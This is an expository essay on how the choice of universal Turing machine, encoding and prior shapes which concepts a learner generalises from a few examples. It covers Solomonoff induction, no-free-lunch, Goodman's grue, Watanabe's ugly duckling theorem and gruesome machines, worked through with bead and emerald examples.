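# How the choice of universal Turing machine and prior shapes concepts learned from little data

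## What do a few examples leave open?

Concept learning is the inference of a general rule from particular cases. For example, a child hears people call a few animals dogs and goes on to apply the word to others. In learning theory, a concept is a rule that sorts objects into members and non-members, and a category is the set of its members. Many rules fit a handful of examples equally well but disagree about other cases. To generalise, a learner must therefore favour some of these rules over others. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour them.

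One well-known proposal, which Ray Solomonoff made in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), is to favour what short computer programs can produce. The appeal is that program length seems to owe nothing to the habits of any particular learner. But a program has a length only on some particular computer, and a rule with a short program on one computer may need a long program on another. If so, a learner's natural categories, meaning those it extends readily to new cases, may depend on the computer as well as on the world. (Whether any category is natural apart from a learner is in dispute.)

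### Eight kinds of bead

Suppose that beads differ only in color (red or white), pattern (spotted or plain) and size (large or small), which makes 2^3 = 8 kinds. A concept includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 concepts. Someone labels three kinds: the white, plain, small bead is out, while the red, plain, small bead and the red, spotted, large bead are in. Each of the other five kinds could be in or out, so 2^5 = 32 concepts still fit the labels.

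What about a red, spotted, small bead? Exactly 16 of the 32 concepts include it and 16 exclude it, because every concept that includes it has a twin that differs on that kind alone. The same goes for the other four unlabelled kinds. Here are two of the 32, a familiar one and an odd one (in both senses), where the three features to count are being red, being spotted and being large:

| Kind of bead | Label | "Red" | "Has an odd number of the three features" |
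|---|---|---|---|
| white, plain, small | out | out | out |
| red, plain, small | in | in | in |
| red, spotted, large | in | in | in |
| white, plain, large | none | out | in |
| white, spotted, small | none | out | in |
| white, spotted, large | none | out | out |
| red, plain, large | none | in | out |
| red, spotted, small | none | in | out |

Nothing in the three labels separates them.

With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n kinds of object and 2^(2^n) concepts. After m kinds have labels, 2^(2^n − m) concepts remain, and for each unlabeled kind, half of them include it and half don't. *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, states the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. For any two methods of prediction, among the functions that fit the training data, there are as many on which the first beats the second on unseen cases as the other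 way round. In the bead example, any method gets an average of 2.5 of the five missing labels right over the 32 remaining concepts, even if it guesses against the trend of the examples, so the data can't predict the missing labels without a preference among concepts.

The number of possible concepts grows quickly as features are added. In his essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of "good days on which to play tennis". Three kinds of sky and two values each for temperature, humidity and wind give 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts. Forty yes-or-no features give over a trillion kinds of object and 2^(2^40) concepts. A learner that ruled out none of these concepts in advance would have to see every kind of object before it knew the rule.

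Yudkowsky compares this with a learner whose description language has a restricted set of primitives and ways to combine them. It can state only rules that fix some features and leave the others open ("warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind"). For the tennis days, there are 109 such rules, counting the rule that accepts no day. With forty yes-or-no features, 64 examples can be enough to single out one rule, provided that each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules. The restriction greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but it also leaves the learner unable to express "sunny or warm", so if that is the true rule, the learner cannot find it with any amount of data.

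### Bayes' rule on the beads

A preference need not be as blunt as a ban. A Bayesian learner keeps every concept in play and gives each one a probability before seeing any data, its prior. The likelihood of a concept is the probability that the observed labels would have had if the concept were correct. For the beads, supposing that nobody mislabels, the likelihood is 1 for a concept that fits and 0 for one that does not. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability that the learner gives the concept afterwards:

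P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a concept, d is the data, and the sum runs over all the concepts h′.

An even prior gives each concept a probability of 1/256. After three labels, the 32 remaining concepts have a probability of 1/32 each, and 16 of them include the red, spotted, small bead, so the probability that it belongs to the concept is one half. An even prior is equivalent to believing that a separate toss of a fair coin settled the label of each kind, which is a rather extreme opinion even though the prior looks like the absence of one. Someone who believed this could see the labels of seven of the eight kinds and still have no idea about the last.

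Suppose the prior instead favors three concepts, "red", "spotted" and "large", with 49/400 each, and gives 1/400 to each of the other 253 (these figures were chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple). The labels rule out "spotted" and "large", because the red, plain, small bead is in the concept. "Red" survives with its 49/400, along with 31 other concepts at 1/400 each, for a total of 80/400. Dividing by that total gives "red" a posterior of 49/80, about 61%. The red, spotted, small bead belongs to "red" and to 15 of the other survivors, so the probability that it is in the concept is (49 + 15)/80, or 80%.

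So the learner has gone from one half to four fifths entirely because of the prior. Many Bayesians accept this. As Sterkenburg (2026) describes their view in *Solomonoff Induction*, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by conditionalization, but leaves the starting point free. On this view, a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and nobody can justify them absolutely. If that is right, we can say little more about the figure of 49 than that it belongs to this learner. Solomonoff's proposal attracts people because it seems to offer more.

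### Programs as a measure of simplicity

The tilted prior favours "red" because "red" mentions a single feature. Extending this preference to all rules requires a measure of simplicity that covers even rules nobody has thought to list. Program length is one such measure. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. Given a coded description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, it produces what the other machine would have produced. A laptop is a fair approximation, apart from its finite memory. The reference machine is the universal machine on which program lengths are measured.

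The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a reference machine U is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U produce x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

This definition applies to concepts once we write them as strings. We can list the eight kinds of bead in a fixed order, with the four white ones first, and write 1 for each kind the concept includes and 0 for each kind it excludes. In one such order, "red" is 00001111 and "odd number of features" is 01101001. Eight bits are too few for program length to mean much. But with twenty features, a concept is a string of about a million bits, and "red" still has a very short program on any ordinary machine (print half a million zeros, then half a million ones). Most concepts have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than concepts. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter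 than itself.

Solomonoff's prior turns lengths into probabilities. Imagine feeding the reference machine an endless random input, one fair coin toss per bit. The chance that the input begins with a particular program of length |p| is 2^−|p|. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

The sum runs over the programs p that make U print a string beginning with x, leaving out any program that only adds bits to a shorter one that already does so. To predict the next bit after x, the learner compares M_U(x1) and M_U(x0) with M_U(x). Short programs carry most of the weight, since a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. People therefore often treat M_U(x) as roughly 2 to the power of minus the complexity of x, although Sterkenburg points out that the two can differ by more than a constant factor. In *Algorithmic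 probability*, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) write that the prior's main drawback is that no algorithm can compute it, so in practice people can only approximate it.

This prior can seem neutral, partly because it leaves so little out. Every pattern that a computer could generate has some program and therefore some weight, whereas "sunny or warm" had none in the restricted language of the tennis days. The coin also treats all programs of the same length alike, which looks fair, and the resulting preference for short programs looks like a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Even the choice of machine can seem unimportant, because any universal machine can run another's programs after a fixed preamble, so changing the machine alters complexities by at most a constant. Solomonoff's paper nevertheless treated how far the models depend on the exact Turing machine as an open question. The paper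 offered few rigorous results, according to its abstract, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave the theory a rigorous foundation some years later.

### Where the learner's ontology enters

An ontology here means the set of objects, variables and properties a learner uses to represent the world. In the bead example, the ontology was given in advance as colour, pattern and size. An ontology also enters Solomonoff's construction, in three distinct ways: through the encoding of the observations, the reference machine and the weights on hypotheses.

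We choose how to encode the beads before any program runs, and that choice also affects what a learner concludes. *Limitations* has an example that applies directly to the beads. We can replace the three features with three others: whether the bead has an odd number of the old features, whether it is red or spotted but not both, and whether it is spotted or large but not both. The new features still distinguish all eight kinds of bead. Suppose a learner uses them with the same tilted prior as before, giving 49/400 to each concept that mentions a single feature and 1/400 to each of the rest. The same three labels rule out two of its single-feature concepts and leave "odd number". The red, spotted, small bead has two of the old features, so this learner puts the probability that the bead is in at 16/80. It is therefore 80% confident that the bead is out, while the learner using the old features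 is 80% confident that it is in, even though both have the same evidence and the same rule for assigning priors.

Whether "odd number" or "red" looks like a contrived compound depends on which features a learner starts from. To a learner that starts from the new features, "red" is the compound, because a bead is red when exactly one of "odd number" and "spotted or large but not both" holds. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" raises the same difficulty. The textbook argues in *Limitations* that this need not make anyone distrust simplicity, because languages have evolved to be useful and people often choose representations that make learning work, as when they store an image as a grid of pixels. That seems right as far as it goes, but it explains how a vocabulary could deserve trust by appealing to its history of use, which the three labels do not contain.

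The reference machine can make the same difference with the encoding held fixed. In the order that makes "red" 00001111 and "odd number" 01101001, a machine with a short built-in instruction for runs of equal symbols will favour "red", while one whose shortest instruction counts features and checks whether the count is odd will favour "odd number". Both machines can be universal. A change of machine can always reproduce a computable change of encoding, since a machine can translate before it prints, but in practice different people make the two choices. Whoever builds the sensors or draws up the table of data chooses the encoding, often without considering how it will affect induction.

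Fixing the encoding and the machine still leaves open how steeply probability should fall as programs get longer. If the tilted prior had favoured one-feature concepts by 9 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, the 80% would have been 60%; at 129 to 1, it would have been 90%. The weights also depend on which programs are counted. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* distinguishes weighting a hypothesis by its shortest encoding alone from weighting it by the probability that random code produces it, which also counts longer programs for the same hypothesis.

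These last two choices are closely related. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that every Solomonoff prior is a weighted average over an effective list of hypotheses (roughly, all those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). By the same theorem, every such average with computable weights is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing weights. This undercuts much of the claim to neutrality, since ordinary Bayesians could already choose their weights freely.

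None of this would be troubling if the data soon corrected it. Suppose someone now labels the small, red, spotted bead as belonging to the concept. The learner that describes beads by colour, pattern and size raises its probability for "red" to 49/64, about 77%. The learner with the other vocabulary must reject "odd number". Its 16 remaining concepts have equal weight, so it again gives each of the four unseen kinds a one-half probability of belonging. Although it has seen half the kinds of bead, it has no basis for predicting the rest. A Solomonoff learner does better because it always has other programs to consider, and on any computable sequence its predictions converge to the correct ones whichever universal machine it uses. But convergence describes what happens as the data grow without limit. It does not settle whether the encoding, the machine and the weights still decide what such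 a learner takes to be a natural category after only three or four examples.

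## Can logic alone say which categories are natural?

Most people would call "red" a better category of bead than "has an odd number of the three features". Two arguments from the middle of the twentieth century challenge the idea that logic supports this preference because "red" looks like one property and its rival like a combination of three. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, made one argument using an invented colour word, and Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, made the other by counting predicates. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats both as examples of a single "logico-linguistic" type of relativity and offers a general theorem to cover them.

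### Grue and bleen

Goodman presented his "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time t, an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Bleen is defined the same way, with green and blue swapped. A grue emerald that stays in the ground until after t has been blue all along, so nothing has to change colour at t.

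The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist who has recorded many emeralds, all examined before time t and all green. Her records would also be true if she replaced "green" with "grue", which applies to green things examined before t and to blue things not examined before t. Generalising with "green" leads her to expect that the first emerald examined after t will be green, while generalising with "grue" leads her to expect a blue one. Both generalisations have the same number of instances and no exceptions, so their logical form gives her no reason to prefer either. Logical form is also not enough in more ordinary cases. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is one.

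An obvious complaint is that "grue" has a date hidden in it. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that induction should use only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place. But whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts from:

| Word | Starting from green and blue | Starting from grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| grue | examined before t and green, or not so examined and blue | basic |
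| bleen | examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green | basic |
| green | basic | examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen |
| blue | basic | examined before t and bleen, or not so examined and grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". A ban on definitions that mention dates would also exclude legitimate concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang, which depends on a position in time but is still a legitimate concept in cosmology.

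The claim that green is simpler has the same problem. English has a single word for "green" and needs a two-branch definition for "grue", but in the other language "grue" is the single word and "green" needs the definition. Measuring simplicity by program length doesn't solve this, because the machine determines which program is shorter. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) calls a machine "gruesome" if the grue-like pattern has the shorter program on it. Instruments don't settle the question by themselves either. Green things reflect light of roughly the same wavelength before and after t, but anyone can define a grue-like twin for "same wavelength" too.

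### The ugly duckling theorem

The natural logical measure of similarity between two things is the number of predicates they share. Watanabe proved that if every predicate counts equally, this number is the same for any two different things. He named the theorem after Andersen's story because, on this measure, an ugly duckling and a swan are just as similar as two swans. So a learner can't avoid asking which words are basic by counting all shared predicates equally and extending a concept to whatever most resembles its known members.

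The beads can be used to prove that any two different kinds share the same number of predicates. If we count two predicates as one when they are true of exactly the same kinds of bead, there is one predicate for each set of kinds, which makes 2^8 = 256. For any two different kinds, A and B, a predicate true of both can be true or false of each of the other six kinds, so there are 2^6 = 64 such predicates. By the same count, 64 predicates are true of A but not B, 64 are true of B but not A, and 64 are true of neither. The proof uses only the fact that A and B are different. With n kinds, any two share 2^(n−2) predicates.

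Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance by dividing the number of predicates two things share by the number true of at least one of them. Every pair of kinds then scores 64/192, or one third. Blumson points out that the argument also works in finite cases like this one, so such results can't be due to any two things sharing infinitely many properties, which is the explanation philosophers often give.

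Some pairs of kinds are again more similar than others once we give some predicates more weight. Suppose we count only predicates that fix some of the features and leave the rest open, such as "red and small", along with the predicate that fixes none. Two kinds that agree on k features share 2^k of these. The table compares the red, plain, small bead with three others. The last column uses the alternative vocabulary from the previous section, in which "odd number" is a basic feature.

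| Compared with the red, plain, small bead | Shared, of all 256 predicates | Shared, using colour, pattern and size | Shared, using the alternative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, spotted, small | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| red, spotted, large | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| white, spotted, large | 64 | 1 | 4 |

The bead that is most similar in one vocabulary is the least similar in the other. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, concludes that we are biased towards the features we start with, so someone has to have a good idea of which ones to choose. The philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny go further in a book on biodiversity, which Blumson quotes. They call it hopeless to classify a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee by overall similarity, arguing that if any characteristic counts, all three are equally alike.

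A less drastic response is to deny that every predicate stands for a real property. Blumson tests several versions of this and finds that many fail. If a property exists whenever something satisfies the predicate, two different things still score one third. If the only properties are complete descriptions, like "red, plain and small", two different kinds share none and every pair scores zero. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held a view in between, allowing properties to combine by "and" when something has both, but not by "or". If "red" and "spotted" are properties and some bead is both, then "red and spotted" is also a property. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and spotted", which joins two different properties by "or", so "red" can't be a property. The same argument works for any two different properties of one thing. Each thing therefore has at most one property,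 and every pair of different things again scores zero.

Blumson concludes that we should keep all the predicates but weight them, and he thinks logic can partly constrain the weights. Each predicate has a degree of peculiarity, and more peculiar predicates get less weight. A predicate is at least as peculiar as any predicate that entails it, so "red and small" weighs at least as much as "red", and "red or small" at most as much. He rejects letting peculiarities add up as probabilities do. If "red" and "yellow" were equally peculiar, and "orange" and "purple" were too, then "red or orange" would have to be exactly as peculiar as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things are more alike than yellow and purple things. He therefore requires only that when incompatible predicates are joined by "or", the result is at least as peculiar as the sum of their peculiarities.

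These rules constrain the weights, but they cannot favour "red" over "odd number". Each predicate is true of four of the eight kinds, and two of the red kinds also have an odd number of features. If the other two red kinds change places with the two white kinds that have an odd number, the set of red kinds becomes the set of odd ones. The exchange preserves every entailment between predicates, so it doesn't affect anything in Blumson's rules. For any permissible weighting that favours "red", there is therefore another that favours "odd number" by the same amount. Likewise, green and blue objects form four kinds when they are also sorted by whether someone examines them before t, and exchanging the two unexamined kinds turns "green" into "grue" and "blue" into "bleen". A predicate true of four kinds differs logically from one true of three, but logic alone provides no basis for choosing between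 two predicates true of equally many.

### No free lunch, and on what conditions

The ugly duckling theorem is in effect a no-free-lunch result for a single example, since it rests on the same counting as the no-free-lunch theorem from the previous section. Of the 128 concepts that include kind A, 64 also include B, whichever other kind B is. A learner with an even prior that has seen only A labelled therefore gives B a one-half probability of belonging to the concept, however much B looks like A.

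The result, in the form used here, assumes that there are finitely many kinds of object, that the labels contain no errors, and that every concept has the same weight. It also assumes that the score covers only kinds the learner has not seen labelled, that mistakes in either direction count equally, and that the choice of which kinds to label carries no information about the others. If any of these conditions fails, one method may be better than another. If wrongly leaving a kind out is penalized more than wrongly putting it in, a method that always answers "in" will do better than one that always answers "out". If a teacher picks examples near the edge of the concept, a learner who knows this can learn from the choice as well as from the labels.

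The most important condition here is that all concepts get equal weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends Solomonoff's method of prediction and discusses why it appears to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. The two are compatible because Solomonoff's prior weights concepts unevenly. But the theorems don't show which uneven weighting to adopt, and a prior that favoured grue-like concepts would escape them just as well. A reason to favour "green" must come from elsewhere, and philosophers have looked for one in the history of language, in biology, in physics and in the geometry of perception.

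### Entrenchment

Goodman answers that people have used "green" in many predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and have hardly ever used "grue", which makes "green" better entrenched. If two hypotheses conflict and the evidence fits them equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible when its instances support extending it to new cases. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and cases still to examine, and if better entrenched hypotheses override all its rivals. "All emeralds are green" easily meets these conditions.

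For the beads, the rule favours "red". A new word can inherit some entrenchment from an older word it derives from, but if two rival predicates have equally short records of use, the rule doesn't determine which to use.

The usual objection is that this describes our habits without justifying them. Goodman replied that no further justification is available. On his account, we justify rules of inference by adjusting the rules and the inferences we accept to each other until they agree, a method John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. Goodman thought that even the rules of deductive logic have no other support, so it would be unfair to ask more of induction.

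Relying on entrenchment may be enough for people who already share a language. But it also implies that a community that had always projected "grue" would have as good a claim to its categories as we have to ours. Goodman accepted this relativity. He held that categories are right because they are entrenched, not the other way around. A more practical difficulty is that a learner with no history of predictions has no entrenched predicates.

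### Innate similarity

W. V. Quine's answer applies even to a learner that has never used a word. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine connects the grue puzzle with what he calls an innate flair for natural kinds. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, he describes a sense of similarity as "one of man's animal endowments". He attributes this sense to natural selection so far as it fits the regularities of nature and makes our simple predictions succeed. On this view, our evolved nervous system determines the favoured vocabulary, and experiments on how people learn concepts can help identify that vocabulary.

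But all this selection happened before t. An ancestor who expected grue things would have found the same food as one who expected green things, so survival could not have favoured either expectation for being correct after t. A biologist might answer that an animal whose expectations switched at t would need some sort of clock, which would have used energy and brought no benefit. That plausibly explains why we expect green, but it does not show that the expectation will continue to succeed.

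Critics can also call the argument circular, because the theory of evolution rests on induction. The same objection appears in the comments on *The New Riddle of Induction*, a LessWrong post that proposes its own solution to the riddle. The post's author replies that evolution is background knowledge in the argument, not its conclusion. Quine, who thought philosophy should take its account of the world from the sciences, could say much the same. This reply works if the question is where our categories come from, but it will not satisfy someone who doubts that any past success is evidence about cases after t.

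Quine thought that people's innate sense of similarity changes as they grow up and that science eventually replaces it with standards based on theory. For example, "vertebrate" began as a word for animals with a backbone, and biologists later came to understand the group by its common ancestry. It is unclear whether this process leads to a single privileged set of kinds. Hacking (2007), in a paper also called *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman in speaking of relevant kinds and doubts that natural kinds form a well-defined class.

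### Natural properties

David Lewis held that the difference between green and grue lies in the world, not in the learner. Blumson quotes him as saying that any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others, so properties in this broad sense cannot explain resemblance. Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that physics has a short list of fundamental ones, such as the charges and masses of particles. On this view, a community that projects "grue" is mistaken about how the world is divided, even if its language has worked well so far.

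Jonathan Schaffer objected that everyday objects do not usually resemble one another in their fundamental physical properties. Particle charge, for example, is not what makes two red beads alike. A defender of Lewis can answer that everyday properties derive from the fundamental ones and are natural to a lesser degree. But this brings back some of the original problem. If a property is less natural the longer its definition in fundamental terms, its naturalness depends on the rules for combining those terms, and a list of charges and masses does not supply those rules.

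Another problem is how a learner could tell which properties are natural. Physicists found their list by induction, using predicates they already trusted. Lewis can fairly reply that he was explaining what makes a property natural, and that a property can be natural whether or not anyone knows it. A learner with three labelled beads would still need some way to find out which properties are natural, or the luck to start with the right predicates.

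### Convex regions

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors uses geometry to say which concepts are natural. He represents objects as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. He proposes that natural concepts correspond to convex regions, which contain everything between any two of their points. Blumson quotes his reaction to Watanabe's result, which was that he saw no way to define similarity by counting shared properties. In a conceptual space, similarity can be defined by distance instead.

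Grue fails the test if the dimensions are hue and the time of first examination. A deep green stone first examined a day before t is grue, and so is a barely blue one first examined nine days after t. A stone halfway between them is green and first examined four days after t, so it is bleen.

Convexity also narrows the choice of concept surprisingly far when there are few examples. For the beads, a kind lies between two others if it has every feature value on which they agree. The convex concepts are those that fix some features and leave the rest open, plus the concept with no members, for a total of 28 out of 256 possible concepts. In the three original labels, the two members share only their redness, so everything red lies between them, and a convex concept that contains both must contain every red bead. The only larger convex concept includes every bead, which the label on the white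 bead rules out, so "red" is the only convex concept that fits.

But if the dimensions are the alternative features, two convex concepts fit the same labels. One is "odd number", and the other is narrower because it also requires a bead to be either both spotted and large or neither. Both exclude the red, spotted, small bead, which "red" includes. Grue also becomes convex if the colour axis is redrawn so that green and blue trade places for anything not examined before t. Convexity can therefore pick out a concept only after the dimensions have been chosen on other grounds.

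A defender of Gärdenfors can reply that nobody is free to redraw the dimensions, because they are supposed to be those of a learner's actual perception and thought. This makes the proposal testable for people and other animals, because we can measure their judgments of similarity. It also brings the answer close to Quine's, and leaves open the same question of why dimensions that have worked so far should go on working. But like the language that could not express "sunny or warm", a learner limited to convex concepts can never learn "odd number" in the original space, even from a complete set of labels.

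## How does the choice of machine change which category is simplest?

The choice of reference machine determines whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter program, much as the choice of vocabulary determines which has the shorter definition. But defenders of program length can cite something Goodman's opponents lacked, a theorem from the 1960s that limits how much the choice of universal machine can matter. Whether the theorem helps a learner with few examples depends on how large the limit is and exactly what it limits.

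### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a string t, which programmers would call an interpreter, that lets U run V's programs. When U reads t followed by any program p, it prints whatever V prints on p alone. Putting t in front of V's shortest program for x therefore gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + |t|. Similarly, another interpreter, s, lets V run U's programs, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + |s|. The translation constant c is the larger of |t| and |s|. It does not depend on x, because neither string does.

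Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the theorem independently, although Solomonoff proved it only informally, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). The same reasoning works for Solomonoff's prior. The probability that random coin tosses begin with t is 2^−|t|, so M_U(x) is at least 2^−|t| times M_V(x).

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) warns that the theorem does not cover every machine that can compute everything computable. For example, a machine W might run U's programs only if each bit is doubled, so that 011 becomes 001111. W can do whatever U can, but every program is twice as long, so no constant bounds the difference in length. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, adopt a definition that excludes W. It requires a universal machine to read a code word for some other machine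 and then that machine's own program, unaltered.

### Which comes first, the machines or the string?

For any two machines U and V, the theorem gives a single constant c that limits how much their complexities can differ on any string. Once the machines are fixed, the largest possible difference per symbol therefore shrinks as strings get longer. If c is 1,000 bits, the two complexities of a million-bit string differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

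There is no such guarantee if the string is fixed first and the machine is chosen afterwards. Sterkenburg points out that the difference between the string's complexities on two machines can then be "literally anything", as can the ratio between the probabilities that two Solomonoff priors give it. A machine can make a string x simpler by having a one-bit instruction that prints it. This lowers x's complexity by at most K_U(x) bits, since no program has a negative length. Another machine can make x more complex by responding to 1p by running U on p, but printing nothing if the result would be x. It runs U without this exception only when the input starts with n zeros, in which case it runs U on the rest. The shortest program for x is then n bits longer than on U, while the shortest program for any other string is at most one bit longer, and n can be any number.

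Delahaye and Zenil (2008) point out in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that if one string is simpler than another on some universal machine, there is another universal machine on which the order is reversed. A learner with a few examples has only one short string of data, so it faces the same problem of which machine to use.

### A gruesome machine

Suppose each bit records the colour of an emerald, 0 for green and 1 for blue, and time t falls after the tenth emerald. "All emeralds are green" then predicts zeros for ever, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts ten zeros followed by ones. Neth writes toy Python programs for both patterns. The green program has two lines, and the grue program has six because it needs a counter.

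Let U be a machine with a similar bias, on which the shortest program for "all zeros" takes 10 bits and the shortest for "ten zeros, then ones" takes 25. (These lengths are invented.) Let V be a second machine that prints ten zeros and then ones if its input starts with 0. If its input is 1 followed by p, V runs U on p. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit added at the start.

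| Machine | "All zeros" | "Ten zeros, then ones" | Odds from the shortest programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 bits | 25 bits | 2^15 = 32,768 to 1 for "all zeros" |
| V | 11 bits | 1 bit | 2^10 = 1,024 to 1 for "ten zeros, then ones" |

Ten green emeralds fit both patterns, so they don't change these odds. If we count only the two patterns, a learner that uses V is 99.9% sure the eleventh emerald will be blue, while a learner that uses U is even surer it will be green. The invariance theorem still holds. Translating from U to V takes one bit, and translating from V to U takes at least 24, because the second pattern takes 25 bits on U and one on V. Those few bits are enough to change the odds by a factor of 2^25, about 34 million.

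V's advantage for the grue-like pattern is fragile, though. Half of all random inputs start with 0 and half with 1, so V's prior has a simple form:

M_V(x) = ½ + ½ M_U(x), if "ten zeros, then ones" begins with x

M_V(x) = ½ M_U(x), if it does not

If the eleventh emerald is green, the second line applies from then on. The factor ½ cancels when the learner divides one probability by another to make a prediction, so after a single surprise the learner using V makes the same predictions as the learner using U.

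### Staying gruesome for longer

Moving the switch later is one way to protect a built-in pattern. If V's one-bit program prints a million zeros before the ones, the odds in its favour stay above 1,000 to 1 for a million observations, because both patterns predict the same colours for those emeralds. The learner behaves normally until it reaches the last of them.

Making the learner wrong repeatedly takes more built-in patterns. Let V20 print ten zeros and then ones on the input 0, eleven zeros and then ones on 10, twelve zeros and then ones on 110, and so on for twenty patterns. After twenty 1s, it runs U on the rest of the input. Once the data have refuted the earlier patterns, the next one has at least half of the remaining weight. So if the data are all zeros, the learner gives a 1 at least an even chance of coming next after the tenth zero and after each further zero up to the twenty-ninth.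 The thirtieth zero refutes the last built-in pattern, and from then on the learner predicts as it would with U.

"All zeros" now takes 30 bits instead of 10, and some such increase is unavoidable. Each time the learner gives a wrong bit at least an even chance, the probability it assigns to the zeros so far falls by at least half. But that probability can never fall below 2^−30, because the 30-bit program for "all zeros" continues to fit. So a machine on which "all zeros" takes b bits can cause at most b such failures on that sequence. If the learner favors the wrong bit by 1,024 to 1 each time, each failure divides the probability by about 2^10, so the machine can cause only about b/10 failures.

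A machine can therefore stay gruesome for any chosen number of observations, provided it is built to require a long enough program for the ordinary pattern. Such a machine can still be simple. V20 contains a rule for counting leading 1s and the number 20. If 20 is replaced with a million, "all zeros" takes 1,000,010 bits, but U still needs only the counting rule and the number to imitate the new machine.

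Sterkenburg makes a related point about approximations to Solomonoff's prior, which in practice must limit computation. For any computable prediction method, one can define a universal machine that emulates only that method within the limit. Every computable method would then count as an approximation to Solomonoff prediction on some machine, so the advice to "approximate the Solomonoff prior" would not rule out any of them unless the machine were specified.

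### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

M_V is a weighted average that gives weight ½ to one pattern and ½ to U's prior. This is a simple case of the equivalence between machines and weights. Wood and colleagues proved that equivalence in both directions, except for the probability of the empty string, which is irrelevant to learning. Earlier proofs had shown only that Solomonoff priors and weighted averages agree up to a constant factor.

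To get from a machine to its weights, sort its programs by their opening code word. Every program that produces output consists of a code word for some machine i and a program for that machine. The chance that random input begins with a code word of length L_i is 2^−L_i, and after that the coin tosses are random input for machine i. So

M_U(x) = Σ 2^−L_i λ_i(x)

where λ_i(x) is the chance that machine i, fed with coin tosses, prints a string that begins with x. Each λ_i is a hypothesis about the data, possibly one that involves chance, and its weight depends only on the length of its code word.

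To turn weights into a machine, we assign code words of the right lengths. Suppose the grue-like pattern is to get weight 5/8, the all-green pattern 1/4, and U's prior the remaining 1/8. Since 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8, the grue-like pattern gets two code words, 0 and 100. The all-green pattern gets 11, and 101 makes the machine run U on whatever follows. No code word begins another, so the machine can detect where each one ends, and the probabilities of the four add up to one. A weight such as 49/400 has an infinite binary expansion and needs infinitely many code words. A standard result on codes guarantees that a machine can assign them as it goes along, provided the weights total at most one.

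So for any finite list of patterns and almost any odds among them, some universal machine has a prior with very nearly those odds.

The theorem also weakens the link between the prior and brevity. Sterkenburg describes an extension in which the input comes from some other computable source instead of a fair coin. If the source is a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, an input that starts with twenty 1s is about twelve times as likely as one that starts with two 0s, so short programs no longer have a general advantage. Yet the set of priors produced by all suitable universal machines is the same as with a fair coin. The same prior can therefore be described as a preference for short programs on one machine and as something else on another, which makes it hard to justify the prior by its preference for short programs.

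One could object that machines like V and V20 exist but are contrived, and that the machines people actually use have small translation constants and rank categories by simplicity in roughly similar ways. This is an empirical claim, and there is some evidence about it.

### Interpreter sizes

Kolmogorov expected the complexities on different "reasonable" machines to "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", as quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* Even a difference of hundreds of bits would be large for a learner with little data, since 100 bits corresponds to odds of 2^100, or about 10^30, to 1.

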